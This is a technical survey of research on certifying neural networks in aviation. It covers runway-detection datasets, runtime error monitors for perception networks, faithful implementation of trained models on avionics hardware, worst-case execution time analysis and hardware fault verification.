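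LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images from five generators: Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which rely on satellite or aerial pictures, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The dataset covers 260 of the world's busiest airports, most of which have more than one runway. The first version handled only one runway at a time, although airports with two or more runways account for 80 per cent of commercial traffic.

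The five sources give slightly different positions for the same runway, and an error of a few metres makes a corner label useless. For each source, the team therefore placed a virtual camera above every runway threshold. A neural network trained on 500 hand-labelled images found the corners, and the software converted them back into coordinates. The reference labels depend on another learned detector, and an authority would presumably want evidence about that detector too.

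When several runways are in view, the software checks whether the aircraft is inside each one's approach cone. If a quantity exceeds its limit but is no more than twice that limit, the runway belongs to an "extended ODD". This margin catches borderline cases, where small shifts between the sources can move a quantity across the limit.

Bougacha and colleagues then tested whether a detector should learn from these near-boundary runways. They trained two versions of a YOLOv8 detector and scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many runways a detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how well its rectangles fit. A perfect detector scores 1.

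| Runways used as training targets | mAP inside the ODD | mAP including the margin | Near-boundary runways found (of 8,178) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD only | 0.697 | 0.650 | 4,632 |
| ODD and margin | 0.627 | 0.694 | 7,808 |

The drop from 0.697 to 0.627 looks worse than it is, because the score inside the ODD adds a false alarm for every near-boundary runway that a detector reports. The team also calculated a score that counts whichever near-boundary runways give each detector its best result. The detector with the wider training scored slightly higher on this measure, at 0.698 against 0.688. It is more useful when the aircraft drifts a little outside the cone, but it also reports more runways that the aircraft is not properly lined up with, so another component would have to choose the right one.

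Many of the lost points come from rectangles that fit loosely. The detector trained only inside the ODD scores 0.967 there when an IoU of 0.5 counts as a match, but 0.812 when a match requires 0.75. A loose fit can matter for landing, since a rectangle that cuts off a corner of the runway spoils the image for the next stage.

The team also trained eleven detectors on different combinations of the five sources. The one trained on all five had the best average score. Its training set was also the largest, so the variety of sources may not be the only reason. The detector trained on X-Plane alone did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, probably because it had adapted to that simulator's runway models and textures. Google Earth gave the best results of any single source.

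A detector that fails when the rendering software changes may also fail with a real camera, and the first LARD has too few real frames (103) to show whether it would. Like the first LARD, LARD 2.0 includes only clear daylight scenes, so that its sources are comparable. Its flight simulators can produce cloud, bad weather and night scenes, and the team plans to add these later.

### What a monitor should detect

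No test set contains everything a camera will meet, so researchers also want to detect trouble in flight. Dario and colleagues, from LAAS, Thales and ONERA among others, distinguish three kinds of monitor:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is still inside the ODD.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects inputs that are unlike the training data, for instance because of fog or a camera fault.
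- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the network itself is making an error, using its output or internal values.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022, presented at AAAI 2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued that a monitor's ability to recognise unfamiliar data, which many researchers have used to judge monitors, is a poor proxy for its ability to catch errors. They defined a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. This differs from the training distribution because a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is also unclear. When the team doubled the brightness of its test images, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every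 error it caught.

The team then simulated a perfect OOD monitor, which always correctly identified whether an image came from the original test set or from a collection of unfamiliar data. They tested it with 27 such collections and two network designs. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the monitor missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse on altered images and on images designed to cause errors. These tests used small photographs of everyday objects and house numbers, but the objection also applies to runways. The paper recommends judging monitors by the errors they catch. It also suggests leaving out the network's mistakes on the training data when fitting a monitor. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent.

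### Lessons from emergency landings

A monitor that catches many errors can still do little for safety if it rejects too many good answers. The chair's work on drones illustrates this. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) analysed a 7-kilogram drone that carries a defibrillator over a city. If the drone can no longer navigate, the worst outcome is landing on a busy road, where even a parachute landing can cause a fatal accident. They proposed that authorities accept an automatic search for a landing place as a safety measure if the search avoids roads and a monitor supervises its neural network.

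Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, built a monitored emergency landing system for drones. A network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on. The software then looks for circular areas without roads, cars or buildings and ranks them by hazard. Processing the full-resolution image would take about a minute, so the network first works on a smaller version. The monitor then checks only the proposed areas at full resolution and rejects any that contain a dangerous pixel.

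On 70 unaltered images, the search improved the safety score by 0.50 compared with opening a parachute on the spot (the change can range from −1 to 1). The monitor added another 0.14 and took about two seconds per image. On images with motion blur, it caught 94 per cent of the unsafe circles but also rejected half of the safe ones, and the gain shrank to 0.03. Another monitor estimated the network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. It took about 35 seconds per image and brought almost no further benefit.

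*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) turned this experience into three measures. "Safety gain" is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it. "Residual hazard" is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect network. "Availability cost" is how much of its mission the system loses because of the monitor. Based on a count of unsafe landing zones, the drone's monitor seemed to remove 80 per cent of the hazard. When the team compared the places where the drone would actually land, they found that the monitor removed only about a third. Rejecting a safe zone can be dangerous, because the drone may have no other.

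The second test case was a simulated car with an emergency brake. Without the monitor, the car hit a pedestrian in about 15 per cent of 53 runs. The monitor prevented half of these accidents, but it reduced the share of time the car was moving by 80 percentage points. The simulation exaggerates this reduction because the car never starts again after braking. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, also stresses the need to judge a monitor within the system that uses it.

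### Monitoring the runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to runway detection in April 2026. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small detector, on 6,410 LARD images of 22 runways and tested it on the 2,212 synthetic test images. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one. A detection had to reach an IoU of 0.7 to count, which is stricter than usual.

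Their ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone. The OOD monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects extreme values. The OMS monitor records the range of values in one of the network's last layers during correct detections, and rejects detections outside it. Per 1,000 images, the results were:

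| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch about half of the errors, which is why the study emphasises that they complement each other. But they also reject 408 of the 1,000 images, and rejecting 408 at random would catch about 82 errors. Among the remaining 592 images, the error rate is only 2.5 percentage points lower than without monitors. The OMS monitor alone achieves most of this improvement and rejects far fewer good images. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two catches 23 more errors but also rejects 108 more good images, which is no better than chance.

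The team also altered the test images with five kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at three strengths each. The OOD monitor caught every error under strong defocus blur and strong noise, but only because it rejected every image. In light fog it rejected 400 of 1,000 images, and the error rate among the rest rose from 24.2 to 25.5 per cent. The OMS monitor reacted too little, catching only 47 of 816 errors under the heaviest noise. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the OMS monitor. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because these should be rare.

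Better monitors and a stronger detector could improve these results, since the team chose simple monitors to illustrate the three categories and a stronger detector would make fewer errors. But the test of the ODD monitor was easier than real flight, because the dataset supplied the exact position and attitude. A real aircraft would need another source for its position, such as satellite navigation. If that source failed, the monitor would fail just when a camera-based position was most useful.

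Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Because the experiment treats every image separately, it is still unknown how many rejections a landing could tolerate. A camera takes many pictures during an approach, so the system could probably do without a few. But successive pictures look similar, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one may well reject the next ones too.

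## Does a trained network stay the same on aircraft hardware?

The proofs, tests and monitors described so far concern a trained model running in its developers' software, but the aircraft runs a different program. To produce it, engineers export the model to a file, generate code from the file and compile that code for an avionics processor. Each step can change the results, so ED-324 calls for semantics preservation, which means that the program on the aircraft computes the same function as the trained model.

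### Where the differences come from

The same operation can work differently in two tools. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) compares max pooling in Keras and PyTorch, another common machine-learning library. Max pooling replaces each small window of values with the largest one. If the windows do not fit the image, the library adds empty cells at the edges. Keras adds them only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch adds the same number on opposite sides. For a row with the values 1, 9, 2, 3, 4 and windows two cells wide, one extra cell on the right gives 9, 3, 4, while one at each end gives 1, 9, 4. An engineer converting one version into the other has to add the empty cells as a separate layer.

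Rounding is another source of differences. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A neuron adds many products, and different compilers and libraries may add them in different orders. Some processors also have a "fused multiply-add" instruction, which calculates x·y + z and rounds once instead of twice. These differences are usually tiny, but they can change the network's decision when two scores are almost equal.

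The file format also keeps changing. Many developers exchange models in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which describes a network as a graph of standard operators. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports 18 versions of the operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates across them.

### From NNEF to SONNX

Gauffriau and colleagues first chose a less common format, NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format). It has a published specification and stores the network as readable text, so an engineer can trace each line to the code that implements it. But NNEF did not formally define the order in which a computer may carry out the instructions. The team defined this order with Petri nets, diagrams in which an operation can start only once markers show that all its inputs are ready. They also extended the format to split a neural network across several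 processors, with explicit instructions for sending and receiving data, and showed that the parts together behave like the original.

The team ran a trained network on an NVIDIA Xavier chip with hand-written code. For 100 random inputs, the outputs differed from PyTorch's by about 0.0000001 on average. The team could not remove this difference because they could not determine which convolution algorithm PyTorch had used. Timing was a bigger problem, as the same network took between 16 and 54 milliseconds in ten runs. The team concluded that nobody can guarantee a worst-case time on such a graphics processor.

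NNEF has few users and tools, and members of the chair now contribute to SONNX (Safe ONNX), a safety-related profile of ONNX, meaning a stricter set of rules for using the format. According to Critical Software, a Portuguese company that takes part, the working group also includes Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the French research organisation CEA. The group is writing exact definitions of the ONNX operators. One offshoot, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, formally verifies a small subset of these operators.

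### How exact does the copy have to be?

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) distinguished four levels of description in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. Each level includes everything fixed at the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What it fixes | Evidence it allows |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical functions and the connections between them | Reviewers can check that the program contains the right operators |
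| SL1 | Number format and what happens when a number is too large for it | Engineers can check for overflow |
| SL2 | Order of every addition and multiplication; approximations of functions such as the exponential | Engineers can compare program and description step by step |
| SL3 | Use of registers and arithmetic units; rounding rule | Outputs are identical to the last bit, so test results for the trained model carry over |

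ONNX roughly reaches SL0, although some of its operator definitions lack important details. It falls short of SL1 because it does not define the result when a calculation overflows, such as 127 + 1 in signed 8-bit integers.

Identical outputs are hard to achieve, so Valot and colleagues proposed an error budget for implementations whose outputs differ from the trained model's. The designers state a limit for every measure of accuracy. If the trained model does better than the limit, the implementation may deviate from it by up to the difference. In one test case, a network that estimates a helicopter's weight had a mean absolute error of 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the program on the aircraft could deviate by up to 0.017. The strictest limit, on the share of variation that the model explains, left 0.008.

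The engineers then only have to compare the outputs of the two programs. They need neither the true weights nor the accuracy measures, so a separate team can do this. On an NXP T1042, a processor for embedded systems, the largest deviation over 4,288 samples was 0.0000007, less than one ten-thousandth of the budget. In simulations on a server, 16-bit and 14-bit integers also stayed within the budget, but 12-bit integers and bfloat16, a shortened form of 32-bit floating point, did not.

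A second network, which calculates loads on the aircraft, also passed on the T1042. The reported deviations are only the largest observed, and another input could produce a larger one. The team suggested proving a bound in future work. They also explained how to set the budget for an object detector, by moving the corners of each predicted rectangle in the least favourable direction, but they did not test a detector.

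The engineers always had to adapt the exported ONNX file to the operators that a code generator supported. None of the generators they considered could handle the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so they rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software.

### The dispute over SONNX

In August 2026 much the same team published a fuller account of the weight estimator, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026). They called SONNX promising but described it as a proprietary format that the machine-learning community has not widely adopted. They also argued that its rigid definitions of the operators' algorithms rule out optimisations for particular hardware and make the code much slower. SONNX would also need qualified tools, whose output an authority accepts without a full check. Valot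 also co-authored a 2026 paper on SONNX, so he knows the project well.

Their alternative separates the algorithm from the weights. The designers give the implementers the model in standard ONNX format. The implementers then draw the algorithm in Scade and use its qualified generator to produce C code. A script extracts the weights into a data file with a checksum. DO-178C has rules for such parameter files, so the manufacturer can retrain the network and load new weights without changing the code. The new weights must stay within a fixed limit on their total size so the team can prove by interval bound propagation that no calculation overflows.

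The team also replaced some of the network's functions, including the exponentials, with simple cut-offs at 0 and 1. This saves computing time and keeps values bounded, but it changes the model, which may need more training.

For this version, the team required identical outputs, which they had called "a quite hard constraint" a year earlier. They compiled the program in nine configurations for two processors, and eight matched the trained model exactly on the test set. The ninth used fused multiply-add, and it matched too once a stricter compiler setting turned that off. Since the outputs were identical, the team could reuse the trained model's test results, which gave a mean error of 1.9 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3 per cent.

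This is good evidence for a small network with few kinds of layer, but the method may not work as well for a runway detector. Engineers checked the Scade model against the ONNX file by inspection, so they had to resolve any ambiguity in ONNX themselves. A larger network with more kinds of operator would probably need much more of this work.

The SONNX group does not seem to have replied directly. The programme of a 2026 DATE workshop, *W03 Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, is relevant to the first objection because it describes the group's aim as adapting ONNX to safety-critical use "without diverging from the standard". "Proprietary" also seems the wrong word for a profile that an ONNX community working group is developing in public. But few tools support SONNX so far, and the objection about speed remains open. Much depends on whether the final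 profile prescribes one algorithm for each operator or allows any algorithm that stays within an error limit.

### ACETONE and the worst case

An aircraft cannot use a correct result that arrives too late, so engineers need to know the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware. They cannot determine it from measurements alone, because the slowest case may not occur during the test.

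*ACETONE*, a 2022 paper by Iryna De Albuquerque Silva and three colleagues, introduced the chair's code generator, which produces programs that are easy to analyse. The generator reads a trained network and sorts the layers so that each comes after the layers it depends on. For each layer, it fills in a C template with that layer's dimensions, and it writes the weights into separate files. The resulting program is a plain sequence of loops, each with a fixed number of passes, and every array has a fixed place in memory. A reviewer can find the code for each layer. The program's outputs differ from those of the training software by about one millionth, and ONERA's *ACETONE* repository has the models and commands needed to repeat this comparison.

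A tool called OTAWA then calculates the WCET without running the program. It works out how long each stretch of machine code can take on a model of the processor, multiplies this by the number of passes through the loops, and looks for the most expensive path. The team compared ACETONE with two other generators, Keras2c and uTVM. Besides an ACAS Xu network, they used two small image classifiers, LeNet-5 and CifarNet. ANITI gives these results, in millions of processor cycles:

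| Network | | ACETONE | Keras2c | uTVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | WCET bound | 6.1 | 36.8 | 6.8 |
| | Measured | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| LeNet-5 | WCET bound | 166 | 1,160 | 113 |
| | Measured | 12.2 | 25.8 | 10.2 |
| CifarNet | WCET bound | 3,019 | 97,959 | 3,216 |
| | Measured | 233 | 642 | 194 |

On the ACAS Xu network, the Keras2c program took about twice as long to run as ACETONE's, but its bound on execution time is six times as high. This is because Keras2c uses function pointers, variables that hold the address of the code to run next. OTAWA cannot determine which layer such a call belongs to, so it assumes the slowest layer of that type every time. This overestimate is larger when a network has one very large layer and several small ones. An early version of ACETONE also used function pointers, but the team replaced them by writing each layer's code directly into the main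 function.

ACETONE's advantage over uTVM is much smaller. On LeNet-5, uTVM was faster and its bound was about a third lower than ACETONE's. On CifarNet, uTVM was again faster, but its bound was slightly higher.

The team took its measurements on an ARM Cortex-A15, but OTAWA had no model of that processor, so they calculated the bounds for the lpc2138, another ARM-based chip. None of the bounds is therefore valid for the Cortex-A15, and the table cannot show how cautious they are. It can still show which style of code is easier to analyse.

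### Sharing the work among several cores

ACETONE originally used a single processor core, which is slow for larger networks. Aircraft makers are moving to multi-core processors but are not yet ready to install special chips for neural networks. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues therefore made the generator divide a network among cores (*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, 2026).

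The network is modelled as a graph. Each layer is a task with its own worst-case execution time (WCET), and each connection has a delay that applies only if the two layers run on different cores. A layer cannot start until its inputs have arrived, and a core can run only one layer at a time. The generator has to find the schedule that finishes earliest, and it does this before the flight so that the order never changes during operation. The schedule may run the same layer on two cores, because this is sometimes quicker than having one core wait for the other's result.

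Even with the team's improved formulation, a solver searching for the best schedule needed at least 54 minutes on average for random graphs of 50 tasks and often hit the one-hour limit. A simpler method, which fills idle time where possible by duplicating earlier layers, took two minutes at most and came close to the solver's results when there were many cores. Adding cores stopped helping after about five with the solver and seven with the simpler method, because the graphs had no more branches to run in parallel.

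The generated program has one function per core. For each pair of cores and each direction, a shared array carries the data and a flag shows whether the data is ready. Four cores need 24 such variables.

The team tested the extension on a network based on GoogleNet, an image classifier with parallel branches, and divided it among four cores:

| | One core | Four cores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
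| WCET bound, whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| WCET bound, parallel part | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Measured, parallel part | 0.272 billion | 0.186 billion | 31% |

The overall reduction is small because two convolutions at the start of the network account for 83 per cent of the bound, and the method does not split a layer. Each of the four cores therefore computes both convolutions in full. A designer could divide such layers into parallel branches beforehand, as the team shows for LeNet-5.

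The measured 8 per cent also looks too high. The parallel part saved only 86 million cycles, or less than 4 per cent of the total, and the times for the other layers hardly changed. Even with four cores, the network takes more than two seconds per image at a billion cycles per second, too slow to follow a runway during an approach.

Cores that share a memory also slow each other down. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues left this interference to be studied later and added a margin to each WCET to allow for it. In their measurements, reading the input took more than three times as long with four cores as with one. The bounds again apply to the lpc2138 rather than to the multi-core chip that ran the program. An applicant would need an interference analysis for the actual processor before relying on these bounds.

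### Accelerators and hardware faults

Large image networks will probably need an accelerator, a circuit designed for their calculations. The chair is working with the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an open-source design that engineers can load onto a configurable chip. Its original compiler depended on TVM, a large machine-learning compiler, and did not fit the DO-178C process. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues wrote a new compiler from scratch and used it to run LeNet-5 on VTA simulators (*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, 2025). Faure-Gignoux then moved on to an object detector, which is closer to what camera-assisted landing requires (*Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA*, 2026). He notes that Daedalean, whose landing system inspired the three-stage design, chose an accelerator modelled on the VTA.

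Even a perfect copy of a model can give wrong answers if the hardware fails. A fault may flip a bit in a weight or an intermediate result. Many of these errors will not change the network's answer, but one that turns "car" into "clear" could cause an accident. In CertifAI's work with NXP, Iban Guinebert and his colleagues studied an accelerator that runs LeNet-5 with a separate circuit for each layer. They injected faults to find those that affect the network's function. Because engineers cannot test every fault at every place and moment, the team used formal methods to judge how good a selection of faults was. According to ANITI's slides, this reduced the number of injection points while preserving coverage, but the slides do not include the size of the reduction or the share of faults that proved critical.

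Anthony Faure-Gignoux's doctorate with Airbus extends the question from a car chip to avionics equipment, and from finding dangerous faults to checking the protection against them. In 2024, he, Delmas, Gauffriau and Pagetti published a method for verifying hardware safety strategies with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. If engineers describe the hardware, its possible faults and its protective mechanisms as logical conditions, the solver can look for a fault that gets past the protection. If it proves there is none, the result covers every fault in the description, whereas an injection campaign covers only the faults tested. The VTA could also help, because its open design and simulators let researchers examine parts of the circuit that a commercial chip would hide.
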